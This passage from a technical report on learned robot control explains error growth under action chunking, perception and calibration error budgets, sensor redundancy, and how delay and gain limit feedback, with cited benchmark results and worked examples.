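*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for two of these ways to keep errors from growing. The first guarantee covers action chunks and would surprise most control engineers, who would expect more frequent feedback to help.

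A simplified calculation shows how fewer observations can be better. Suppose the plant multiplies an error by a fixed factor at each step, and the policy's reaction to a new image multiplies it by another fixed factor.

| Plant, per step | Policy, per new image | Change over 5 steps with a new image every step | Change over 5 steps with one new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.9 (stable) | × 1.2 (harmful) | × 1.47 | × 0.71 |
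| × 1.1 (unstable) | × 0.8 (helpful) | × 0.53 | × 1.29 |

In the first row, the plant removes errors and the policy reintroduces them, so the machine does better when the policy reacts less often. In the second row, the policy corrects the errors, so they grow while it carries out a chunk of actions without reacting to new observations.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, on a stable plant, executing actions in sufficiently long chunks keeps the error in operation within a constant multiple of the error on demonstrations, however long the task lasts. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the plant and the policy. Predicting several actions but executing only the first does not give this bound.

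The guarantee needs an assumption known as exponential incremental input-to-state stability. If the same machine starts from two different states and receives the same actions, then

distance after t steps ≤ C × ρ^t × starting distance,

with a single constant C and a single ρ below 1 for the whole task. If the actions differ as well, the effect of each difference must fade at the same rate. The proof further requires that the policy's predicted actions would keep some model of the machine stable, although the model need not be accurate.

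Robot arms often come close to meeting this assumption because a low-level controller pulls the tool towards each commanded position. The assumption fits best when commands are absolute positions, since each new command overwrites the old error. When commands are shifts from the current position, an offset persists through the chunk, which is the borderline case of r = 1.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues agree with both of the theory's predictions. In Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires a precise insertion, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure without a stabilizing position controller, executing chunks severely hurt performance.

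Some researchers disagree about why action chunking, in which a policy chooses several actions at once, helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an older image. On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, ordinary single-step policies succeeded 69 percent of the time, chunked policies 89 percent and delayed policies 94 percent. Because the delayed policies still chose an action at every step, their gain could not have come from making fewer decisions.

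Their explanation is that an older image looks more like the demonstrations because it predates the policy's most recent errors. Delay also helps the policy handle pauses in the demonstrations. A demonstrator who reaches a drawer handle may wait a moment before pulling, and a policy that receives only the latest image cannot represent how long it has already waited.

On Tool Hang, though, single-step policies succeeded 28 percent of the time, delayed ones 52 percent and chunked ones 75 percent. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the chunked policies' advantage over the delayed ones to averaging. A chunked policy learns to predict actions at many different delays, which works somewhat like combining several policies whose errors partly cancel. Choosing the delay at random at every step raised success to 72 percent without chunking.

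In both accounts, the trouble comes from a policy responding immediately to a situation its own errors created. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) points out that this problem is specific to imitation learning. Reinforcement-learned policies and controllers that plan with a model of the machine do best with the fastest possible feedback. One likely reason is that both account for the effects of their own actions during training or planning.

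*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* reports that success usually peaks at an intermediate chunk length, because very long chunks leave the robot slow to react. On the bench arm, a chunk of five actions lets the tool travel up to a metre without a new image, so something other than the policy has to stop it if a worker reaches in.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

The second guarantee covers plants that are unstable on their own, as long as the expert can stabilize them. It requires a different way of collecting data. While the expert performs the task, software adds small random disturbances to the actions before they reach the machine, so the expert has to keep recovering. The computer records the actions the expert intended, without the disturbances.

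When Zhang and colleagues trained on the noisy actions instead, performance collapsed on HalfCheetah. They also recommend keeping some undisturbed demonstrations, because a policy trained only on disturbed ones learns the normal path less precisely. They proved that with an equal mix of the two, the error in operation is at most proportional to the number of steps times the error on the demonstrations.

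Random noise is crude but works surprisingly well because it pushes a machine furthest in the directions where the machine magnifies errors most. The recordings therefore contain the most recoveries where the policy needs them most. In simulated running tasks, noise performed as well as DAgger, which needs repeated rounds with an expert, and on a simulated humanoid, noise was more reliable.

The mathematics relies on the plant and the expert responding smoothly. Contact breaks that assumption, since a part touching the rim of a hole behaves differently from one just above it. Zhang and colleagues also caution that random noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous work. In the reactor, adding noise would mean deliberately disturbing a live process, which few operators would accept near the temperature where the cooling reaches its limit.

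### Measured error growth in simulated robots

The guarantee for chunks assumes that the plant shrinks small errors at a steady rate throughout the task. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks, from lifting an object to opening a kitchen cabinet. The study used diffusion policies, each trained for a single task, and GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia.

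At each chosen state, Goyal added a small random error to the position part of one action. If the task had a policy, the error matched the size of that policy's typical prediction error. The simulator then ran eight disturbed copies alongside undisturbed ones and recorded how far they moved apart. In one version of the test, the robot carried out the remaining actions without new observations. In the other, the policy chose a new action at every step, using the same random numbers in the disturbed and undisturbed copies so that only the added error could cause a difference.

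If an error grows or shrinks at a steady rate, its logarithm follows a straight line with slope λ, and the factor r in the recursion is e^λ. Where the direction was statistically clear, Goyal labelled a state unstable if the fit showed the error at least doubling over the measurement window, and stable if it showed the error falling by at least half. Goyal classed all other states as unresolved. The table gives results for four of the tasks, using recorded demonstrations without replanning.

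| Task | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 8 steps | Stable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 21.1% | 0.0% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| Tool Hang | 31.3% | 1.4% | 65.6% | 1.2% |
| Coffee | 18.4% | 5.5% | 42.0% | 5.2% |
| Open Cabinet | 3.2% | 1.2% | 74.4% | 2.3% |

Clearly stable states were rare, making up no more than 7 percent of states in any of the twelve tasks in either window. The share of unstable states depended heavily on the window, although both columns describe the same simulated runs. Errors typically grew fast in the first few steps and then levelled off. A line fitted to 8 steps captures mostly the rise, while one fitted to 24 steps also covers the flat part and has a gentler slope.

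With the longer window, between 67 and 96 percent of states were classed as unresolved, mostly because the fitted change was less than twofold and rarely because the measurement was noisy. The early growth did not usually reverse. In many of these states the error grew quickly and then stayed large, which is still a problem if the tool is already outside a 0.1 mm clearance. Part of the early rise may be harmless, since an arm needs a few steps to carry out an altered command in full.

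Tool Hang had the highest median growth rate on demonstrations, at 0.026 per step (r = 1.026), so an error grows to about 1.9 times its original size over 24 steps. The median for moving a can was 0.009, or about 1.2 times. Within that group of four tasks, the ranking is consistent with precise work magnifying errors, but the pattern is weaker across all twelve. Turning on a tap had the second-highest median, at 0.023, and a nut-assembly task had one of the lowest, at 0.009. Goyal does not claim that difficulty causes the growth.

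Replanning almost never turned a state with growing errors into one with shrinking errors. Many of these states moved into the unresolved class, and others stayed unstable. For the single-task policies, the comparison used an 8-step window without replanning and a 24-step window with it, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the longer window. In the recursion, replanning often seems to reduce r to about 1, but seldom clearly below it. When r is 1, small errors in the same direction still add up, as in the case that reached 5 mm after 50 steps.

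These results come from simulations, and real friction, flexing and sensor noise could change the rates in either direction. Goyal added only one error at a time, whereas a working policy makes a new one at every step. The single-task policies had learned from demonstrations without deliberate disturbances, so the results do not show how well a policy would do if it were trained to recover, as Goyal recommends.

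A robot's mechanics can correct some errors that its policy does not. A remote centre compliance, a springy wrist used in assembly, reduces misalignment as a part enters a hole, without any decision by the network. It works only if the error is small enough for the part to catch the edge of the hole.

Some of the risk may also be predictable. Goyal trained a second network to predict from camera images and joint readings whether an error would grow if the robot did not look again. On Tool Hang demonstrations, it ranked a randomly chosen unstable state above a randomly chosen stable one about 91 percent of the time. It was much worse at predicting how fast the error would grow, and its rankings were far less reliable on some other tasks. An engineer could use these predictions to slow the arm where errors are likely to grow, but not to calculate how far off the tool will be.

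## How does sensing error reach the actuators?

Many of the errors that a policy adds at each step begin in the measurements rather than in its training. If the state estimate gives the wrong position for the hole, even a flawless decision component will send the tool to that position.

### Six sources of error

Errors enter at several points between the sensor and the command. Averaging repeated readings is the simplest fix, but it doesn't correct most of these errors.

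| Source | Example | Does averaging remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The measured position of the hole jitters by 0.5 mm from image to image | Mostly |
| Bias | The reactor's thermometer always reads 3 °C low, so the controller holds the batch 3 °C too hot | No |
| Calibration between camera and arm | The camera points 0.5° away from the direction recorded in the software | No |
| Timing mismatch | The image is 50 ms old and the worker is sliding the housing at 100 mm/s, which gives an error of 5 mm | No, as long as the motion continues |
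| Occlusion | The gripper hides the hole | No, because none of the images shows it |
| Misrecognition | The network mistakes a screw hole for the right hole | Only if most of the images give the right answer |

If the noise in each reading is independent, averaging N readings divides its typical size by √N. Twenty-five images would reduce the 0.5 mm of jitter to 0.1 mm. At 30 images a second, this takes about 0.8 seconds, during which the housing has to stay still. The other errors, such as the offset from a misaligned camera, tend to repeat from one reading to the next, so averaging does not remove them, however many images are used.

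A timing error causes a smaller position error when the machine moves more slowly. Suppose a camera is mounted on the arm's wrist, and the software pairs each image with joint angles recorded 10 ms later. At 1 m/s the estimated position of the hole is off by 10 mm, but at 50 mm/s it is off by 0.5 mm.

### An error budget for the arm

On the bench arm, the largest error is likely to come from calibration. The camera measures where the hole is relative to the camera, while the arm needs the position relative to its own base. Software converts one into the other using the camera's recorded position and orientation. If the recorded orientation is wrong by an angle θ, the target shifts by

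shift = distance × tan θ.

A camera 1 m away and misaligned by 0.5° produces a shift of 8.7 mm, which is 87 times the hole's clearance of 0.1 mm and 174 times the arm's repeatability of 0.05 mm. Keeping the shift below 0.1 mm would require the camera's orientation to be accurate to within 0.006°.

An error budget lists all the terms together. The sizes below are illustrative.

| Term | Size |
|---|---|
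| Camera orientation | 8.7 mm |
| Camera position | 1 mm |
| Accuracy of the arm | 1 mm |
| Locating the hole in the image | 0.5 mm |
| Repeatability of the arm | 0.05 mm |
| **Straight sum** | **11.3 mm** |
| **Root-sum-square** | **8.8 mm** |

The straight sum of the errors gives the worst case, in which they all act in the same direction. It also suits errors that grow together because they share a cause, as when heat expands both the arm and the camera's bracket. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total is the root-sum-square (the square root of the sum of their squares). For two errors of 1 mm, this is about 1.4 mm.

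Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest one, the camera's orientation error, accounts for most of the total. Halving it would reduce the root-sum-square from 8.8 to 4.6 mm. Eliminating every other error would only reduce it to 8.7 mm, so money spent on a more repeatable arm would be wasted here.

The root-sum-square describes the spread over many installations. On any single arm, the calibration errors stay fixed, so the tool misses by about the same amount in the same direction every time.

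Published calibration errors are large compared with the bench arm's hole. *3D Hand-Eye Calibration for Collaborative Robot Arm* (2025) reports mean errors of 1.29 mm in position and 0.39° in rotation, and the rotation error alone shifts a target 1 m away by 6.8 mm. The arm in *PlaneHEC* (2025) had the same repeatability as the bench arm, 0.05 mm, but its camera-to-arm calibration was off by 3.35 mm. *Collaborative Human-Robot Surgery for Mandibular Angle Split Osteotomy* (2025) reports a smaller error for a surgical robot with optical tracking, at most 0.65 mm at five test points close to where the surgeon would operate.

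Moving the camera closer to the object reduces the effect of rotation errors. *RoboCulture* (2025) derives a bound in which this effect grows in proportion to the distance between camera and object, while an error in the camera's position adds a constant offset. At 50 mm, a rotation error of 0.5° shifts the target by only 0.4 mm.

*Eye-in-Finger* (2025) tested a camera built into a robot's finger. The researchers deliberately added errors to the robot's calibration, and it made 12 attempts to pick up and place LEGO bricks at each error size. Without the camera, the success rate fell sharply once the error passed 0.8 mm. With the camera, the robot succeeded every time up to 2 mm because it could measure the remaining misalignment directly. At larger errors, the camera's view became more obstructed and the success rate fell.

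### How learned vision differs from an ordinary sensor

The datasheet for an encoder or a thermometer gives its error and the conditions under which that figure holds. Nobody can write such a datasheet for a learned vision model, because its error depends on what is in the scene. A model may locate a grey housing to within half a millimetre but be off by ten millimetres on a shiny one.

An image detector's errors persist because consecutive images look alike. The system in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) remembers a stopped car through isolated missed detections but loses track of it after nine in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the car in 10 percent of images at random, the probability of nine misses in a row would be one in a billion. During glare that raises the miss rate to 95 percent, it would be 63 percent.

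*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) measured the effect of detection errors in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate prevented collisions only until the rate reached about 75 percent. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, so a developer who reports only the average detection rate leaves out the more important number. Repeated errors can also distort quantities that the camera doesn't measure directly. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of rain or snow that repeatedly shifts the measured position of an oncoming car. The system then miscalculates the car's speed and turns left in front of it.

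Learned models can also be badly wrong without any sign of doubt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 short questions that people find easy, more than half of them about images. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but when asked each question four times, they got every answer in a group right for only 86 percent of groups on average.

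About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Partly hidden objects contributed to 16 percent of the failures. Extra reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 points on visual ones.

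Most wrong answers came without a warning. Doubt or alternatives appeared in 39 percent of failures by Anthropic's models, 14 percent by Google's and 7 percent by OpenAI's. Repeating the question would often not have helped, because about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

The test involved no robots. It also overstates how often models fail on ordinary images, because its designers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a second test with 2,876 visual questions, found similar weaknesses. Its designers say it tests a prerequisite for reliable visual assistance, so a good score wouldn't establish that a whole system is reliable. For a robot, the types of error matter more than the rates. An assembly arm must judge positions and directions, often while its own gripper blocks the view.

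### A guarantee that depends on training coverage

Engineers could design a controller to tolerate a learned model's error if that error had a known limit. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) shows when such a limit exists. In the paper's system, a learned model estimates position from each image, and a conventional controller acts on the estimate.

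The difficulty is circular, as with compounding error: perception errors push the machine away from its training data, which makes the errors larger. The theory describes each half of the circle with an inequality:

perception error ≤ R + S × distance

distance ≤ d + g × perception error

Here "distance" is how far the machine is from the nearest training state. R is the largest error on the training images, and S is how fast the error can grow as the machine moves away from them. The machine would stray by d even with perfect sensing, and g measures how strongly the controller turns perception errors into motion. Combining the two gives

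distance ≤ (d + g × R) / (1 − g × S),

provided that g × S is less than 1 and that the machine stays within the region where S is valid.

Suppose R is 0.5 mm, d is 1 mm, S is 0.2, and S is valid up to 10 mm from the training states. With g at 2, the machine is guaranteed to stay within 3.3 mm. With g at 4, the formula gives 15 mm, which is beyond the 10 mm limit, so there is no guarantee. With g at 5, the formula gives no bound. An engineer can lower g by making the controller respond less strongly to the images, but the machine then follows its intended path less closely.

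Dean and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated moving dot and in a driving simulator, where they trained one of the vision models on about 30,000 images. Controllers that met the condition kept the system close to the training data. Standard controllers, designed as if the camera were an ordinary noisy sensor, drove the system away from the training data until perception failed. The researchers also proved that the condition is necessary for some systems.

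The assumptions are hard to meet. Estimating S requires dense sampling around every training state, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten samples along each dimension, a machine with two dimensions needs 100 samples per training state, and one with six needs a million. The error must also change gradually as the machine moves, which isn't the case if a network switches from the right hole to a screw hole after a 1 mm movement.

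In the basic theory, the machine's state alone determines the image. A new lamp or a worker's sleeve in front of the lens changes the image without changing the state, so training images that cover every position of the arm still don't cover these changes. Dean and colleagues can extend many of their results to such disturbances, but only if the disturbances' effect on the state estimate has a known limit. The theory also requires the machine to have known, linear dynamics, as *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) notes. Contact with the edge of a hole breaks this assumption.

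### Tests with a moved camera, different light or a new starting pose

Nobody has such a guarantee for a vision-language-action model, so researchers measure what happens when conditions change. Most start from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best models succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models while changing one of seven factors at a time. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it in place by 2 to 10 degrees. The other factors included the lighting and the arm's starting pose. The table shows success rates for some of the models.

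| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Starting pose changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 43.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 6.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 50.3% |

Changes in lighting usually did less harm than changes in camera position or starting pose. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) suggests this is because the same intention requires different numbers in the action when the viewpoint or starting pose changes. Combined disturbances did more harm than expected from their separate effects, so a system that passes each test separately may still fail when the light changes and someone has also bumped the camera.

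Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-PRO* that some models had largely memorized where objects were. When the researchers moved an object far enough, the arm reached for the object's old position. When they removed the object, the arm still made the grasping motion. On the bench, a policy like that might close its gripper on whatever the worker had put where the part usually sits.

Models have since improved, but unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2 percent success on the LIBERO-Plus tasks with changed starting poses, but 60.9 percent with a moved camera. The best competing model reached about 76 percent with a moved camera. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded 88.1 percent of the time with noisy images, but 9.8 percent with a moved camera.

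Training on varied scenes helps a model handle the kinds of variation those scenes include. Fei and colleagues retrained one model on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success rate with moved cameras from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but with changed starting poses only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

Robot hardware also drifts in ways that no image shows. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the robot's hardware and setup in 881,500 simulated runs with nine models. They tested eleven faults, including moved cameras, worn gripper pads and errors in camera-to-arm calibration, at five levels of severity. For the eight models that ran every task set, average success fell from 93 percent to 91 percent at the mildest level, 77 percent at the middle level and 51 percent at the highest.

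In that study, extra training on visual disturbances helped one model cope with moved cameras but not with calibration errors, which leave the images unchanged. Calibration errors hardly affected X-VLA, a model that outputs absolute positions. It scored 96.8 percent with them and 97.6 percent without. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because absolute commands prevent errors from building up. But absolute commands would not correct an error in the target itself, such as the bench arm's 8.7 mm error.

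Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, applied 22 disturbances to seven models in 93,800 simulated runs. Occlusion reduced success the most, to a third of normal on average. Delayed actions reduced it to 48 percent of normal. The effect of motion blur varied widely between models, with one keeping 69 percent of its normal success and another 2 percent.

The two studies disagree about noise in the reported position of the robot's hand. Cui and colleagues found no effect on success, apparently because the models located the arm visually. Chen and colleagues found that the same kind of noise cut every model's success to about half its normal rate or less. Both studies tested the models OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The size of the noise or the way each team injected it may explain it. Noise in the low-level controller's own readings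 has a clearer effect. When Cui and colleagues added 2 cm of noise there, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96 to 47 percent.

All of these results measure task completion in simulation. A robot that stops short of the part and one that hits the worker's hand would both count as failures, so the figures don't measure how often a disturbance leads to something dangerous.

### Touch and force sensing

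In the last millimetre before insertion, the part and the gripper usually hide the hole from the camera. Force and touch sensors can measure the misalignment there, and they don't depend on the calibration between camera and arm.

*ContactDP* (Xing, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared combinations of sensors on a real industrial arm with a repeatability of 0.03 mm. The arm plugged in three types of electrical connector with clearances of tens of micrometres, 50 times each.

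| Sensors | Success, by connector |
|---|---|
| Camera only | 40–70% |
| Camera and wrist force sensor | 87–93% |
| Camera, force sensor and touch-sensitive fingertips | 96–100% |

Using all three sensors instead of the camera alone halved the average peak force, from 9.4 to 4.7 N. Both policies used the same compliant low-level controller, so the improvement came from better information. The improvement did not carry over fully to new parts. The full system succeeded about 30 percent of the time on two unfamiliar connectors, although ten more demonstrations raised the success rate on one of them to 90 percent.

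Other experiments support this. In *ReTac-ACT* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a policy with touch sensing inserted a peg in 80 percent of trials at the bench arm's clearance of 0.1 mm, compared with 15 and 0 percent for two camera-only policies. *From Reach to Insert* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 67 percent success at 0.05 mm and a 60 percent reduction in maximum force. *TacZero* (Tanaka, 2026) gave touch readings to a general-purpose vision-language model with no training for the task, and it succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 10 without the readings.

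Adding a sensor does not guarantee an improvement. When Ruan and colleagues removed the part of their network that relates touch to vision, success at an easier clearance of 3 mm fell from 90 to 5 percent, below the 40 percent achieved with a camera-only policy. Touch is also limited as a safety measure, since a force sensor in the robot's wrist detects a worker's hand only after the arm has hit it.

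### When a second sensor fails with the first

Redundant sensors help when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two cameras each miss a hand in 1 image out of 100. If the misses are independent, both cameras miss it in 1 image out of 10,000. If instead a fifth of each camera's misses come from glare that blinds both at once, both miss it in about 1 image out of 500, which is 20 times as often.

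In the LIBERO-Plus tests, three models still succeeded 43 to 67 percent of the time with the main camera blacked out, because the wrist camera kept working. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to almost zero. The wrist camera can also make a model look more robust than it is, so *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) blocked the wrist view when testing the effect of moving the main camera.

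Sensors can share a cause of error that is hard to see on a wiring diagram. Two cameras may be mounted on the same bracket, or a technician may have calibrated both against the same wrongly measured target. In the reactor, two thermometers in the same pocket both respond late if residue coats the pocket, and their close agreement makes the reading look trustworthy.

Different vision models can also fail together. In one group of questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three companies, failed the same variant. Replacing the second copy of a network with a competitor's model may therefore add less protection than it seems to. A checker that uses the same obstructed image can also fail along with the model it checks, whatever software it runs.

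Comparing sensors is still useful, because a disagreement reveals that at least one is wrong. *Failing to Learn* (2017) used this to catch missed objects in driving. Detectors often found an object in one image of a stereo pair and missed it in the other, even though the images looked almost the same. With only two sensors, though, the system can't determine which one is wrong. A third allows a vote, provided the same fault hasn't affected two of the three.

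## When does feedback correct an error, and when does it make it worse?

A feedback loop measures the result of each action, compares it with the target and corrects the difference. This brings the measurement to the target, but the machine itself reaches the target only if the measurement is right and the correction is neither too strong nor too late.

### Errors in the actuator and errors in the sensor

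Let x be the tool's distance from the hole, in millimetres along one direction. In the simplest loop, the controller corrects a fixed fraction k of the measured error at every step. Engineers call k the gain:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t)

With k at 0.5, an error of 8 mm falls to 4, 2 and then 1 mm. If the motors deliver only 90 percent of each commanded movement, the error falls by 45 percent per step instead of 50, but it still approaches zero, even if nobody knows what is wrong with the actuator.

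A biased sensor is different. If every measurement is off by b, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − k × (x(t) + b)

and x settles at −b. The gain has dropped out of the answer, so a stronger correction can only take the tool to the wrong place sooner. The bench arm's misaligned camera would hold the tool 8.7 mm from the hole at any workable gain. (If the camera can see the tool as well as the hole, most of this offset cancels, because it shifts both.)

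Feedback can also hide a sensor's gradual failure. If the reactor's thermometer slowly drifts low, the recorded temperature stays at 80 °C while the batches get hotter. Only the positions of the heater and cooling valve change, and few people watch those when the temperature looks normal.

### How delay limits the gain

Now suppose the sensor is accurate but each measurement is d steps old when the controller uses it:

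x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t−d)

Without delay, a controller with a gain of 1 removes a steady 10 mm error in one step. With one step of delay, it keeps correcting errors that it has already corrected, and the error cycles through 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and 10 mm indefinitely. With the same delay and a gain of 1.2, the swings grow by nearly 10 percent per step.

In general, errors die out only if

0 < k < 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1)).

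In *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, Matsunaga (1999) credits this result to earlier work and extends it to two coupled errors. The table also gives a stricter limit, below which a steady error shrinks without overshooting.

| Delay in steps | Errors die out if k is below | No overshoot if k is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
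| 13 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

An arm that overshoots can push the part into the far wall of the hole, so the right-hand column is often the one that matters.

For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the permitted gain. Processing images more often doesn't help much if each one still takes as long. At ten decisions a second instead of five, a 200 ms delay lasts two steps instead of one. The permitted gain per step falls from 1 to 0.62, so the arm can correct only slightly more per second.

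### How gain amplifies noise

A loop can be stable and still shake. Suppose there is no delay, but each measurement contains independent random noise with variance σ². Each step keeps a fraction 1 − k of the old error and adds k times the noise, so once the loop has settled, the variance V of x satisfies V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ². Solving this gives

V = σ² × k / (2 − k).

At a gain of 0.2, the standard deviation of the tool's random error is a third of the sensor's. At a gain of 1 the two are equal, and at 1.8 the tool's is three times as large. With the 0.5 mm of jitter assumed for the bench arm's camera, the tool's error at these gains is 0.17, 0.5 and 1.5 mm, respectively.

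A low gain slows the correction, though. Reducing the jitter to a typical size of 0.1 mm requires a gain of about 0.08, and an initial error of 5 mm then takes about 49 steps to shrink to 0.1 mm, or ten seconds at five decisions a second. If the housing moves in the meantime, the arm lags behind it. Delay also increases the random error, and at a gain of 0.8, a single step of delay doubles it.

### Delays in current robot policies

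A neural policy has no single number k, but it reacts to old images in the same way. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 ms of computing per action chunk on a fast desktop graphics card. For the model π0.5, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured 76 ms plus 10 to 20 ms for the network connection. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports 150 ms for π0.5 and 206 ms for SmolVLA, a compact open model. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured about 405 ms for SmolVLA on an older card. Latency therefore depends on the installation, so an engineer can't copy the figure from the model's documentation.

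The robot's connection to the processor running the model can matter more than the model itself. For π0 at 50 commands a second, Agouzoul lists delay estimates ranging from 3 ms on a datacentre processor beside the robot to 273 ms, or 13 full steps, through a 4G link and a slow cloud server. In the simple loop, moving from the first setup to the second would lower the gain limit from 2 to 0.12.

Published delay figures often omit part of the true delay. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) excludes camera lag from its definition of delay for simplicity. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) counts everything from camera capture to the dispatch of the command, and it distinguishes this true delay from the delay assumed in the control software. If the assumed delay is 60 ms and the true delay is 100 ms, a tool moving at 1 m/s receives a command meant for a position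 40 mm behind it. Chef Robotics' *Latency-Aware Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traced visible shaking in the company's robots to three delays that added up. The company measured each delay and compensated by changing what the policy learned to predict.

### Computing while moving

The simplest way to deal with slow computing is to stop the arm while the network computes. A position-controlled arm can do this, although the pauses slow the work and the worker may still move during them. A process that keeps reacting, or a robot that has to balance, cannot pause.

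The alternative is asynchronous execution, in which the robot carries out one action chunk while the network computes the next. By the time the new chunk arrives, its first few actions are out of date, so the robot skips them. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) points out that the robot then relies more on predictions further ahead, made from older observations. The new chunk may also not fit the motion already under way. Black and colleagues give an example in which the old chunk goes over an obstacle and the new one goes under it. Switching between them produces a violent jerk, and averaging them could steer the arm into the obstacle.

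Black and colleagues, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, proposed a method called real-time chunking. It works in these steps:

1. The software predicts the next delay from recent ones, using the longest to be cautious.
2. It freezes the actions that the robot will carry out during that delay.
3. While the policy generates the new chunk, the method pulls the first actions towards the frozen ones.
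4. Later actions that overlap with the old chunk get a weaker pull, which fades to zero, so new observations can still change them.

The team tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. It performed just as well with 100 or 200 ms of extra delay, while stopping to compute made the robot steadily slower. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate so strongly that the robot's protective stop triggered.

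The extra calculation itself causes some delay, raising the computing time from 76 to 97 ms. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, removed this added delay by simulating delays during training. On real box-building and espresso-making tasks, the total delay averaged 108 ms instead of 135 ms, with similar success and speed. In simulation, the new version did better at delays of two steps or more.

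Agouzoul compared several such methods using SmolVLA on LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks. At 50 commands a second, 20 steps take 400 ms. The success rates are approximate.

| Method | No delay | 20 steps of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to each new chunk on arrival | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking, with training on delays of up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| A small second network that corrects every action | 70% | 58% |

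SmolVLA's success with real-time chunking fell most sharply when the delay exceeded 8 steps. This poor result seems to contradict the robot experiments, which went up to about 16 steps, but those used a different model and most of their tasks allowed retries. A developer would have to test the actual combination of model, task and delay.

The small correcting network held up best of these four because it uses a new observation at every step, which restores some of the feedback that the delay removed. A fifth method, which gives the policy the robot's predicted future state, stayed at around 55 percent, but this test used the true future state, which a real robot would not have. These results are consistent with Lazzati and colleagues' finding that policies can benefit from older images, because their policies had learned to act on such images, whereas an ordinary policy treats an old image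 as current.

Smooth motion is also easy to mistake for quick reactions. *FASTER* (2026) notes that methods in this area focus on smooth motion between chunks and often overlook how quickly a robot responds to something new. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) similarly notes that a robot can always have its next action ready and still be slow to react.

Faster models reduce the delay itself. According to *FlashVLA* (2026), generating the actions takes 75 percent of π0.5's computing time, and a new method makes that step up to 20 times faster. The camera, the network connection and the image processing still add delay.

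### Bode's integral

Even in a loop with no computing delay, reducing one kind of error increases another. Suppose the housing vibrates, so that it sits 1 mm to the left of its average position in one image and 1 mm to the right in the next. An arm that doesn't respond to the vibration is always 1 mm off. An arm that corrects after each image moves toward where the housing has just been, and with a gain of k its error is 2/(2 − k) mm. That is 1.1 mm at a gain of 0.2, 2 mm at 1, and 10 mm at 1.8. Raising the gain from 0.2 to 1 lets the arm remove a lasting offset in one step instead of many, but it nearly doubles the error from this vibration.

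The engineer Hendrik Bode found that such trade-offs follow a general law. Let S(ω) be the error with feedback divided by the error without it, for a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. Engineers call S the sensitivity. For a stable plant with a linear controller that is itself stable, and with the limited bandwidth of real equipment,

∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero up.

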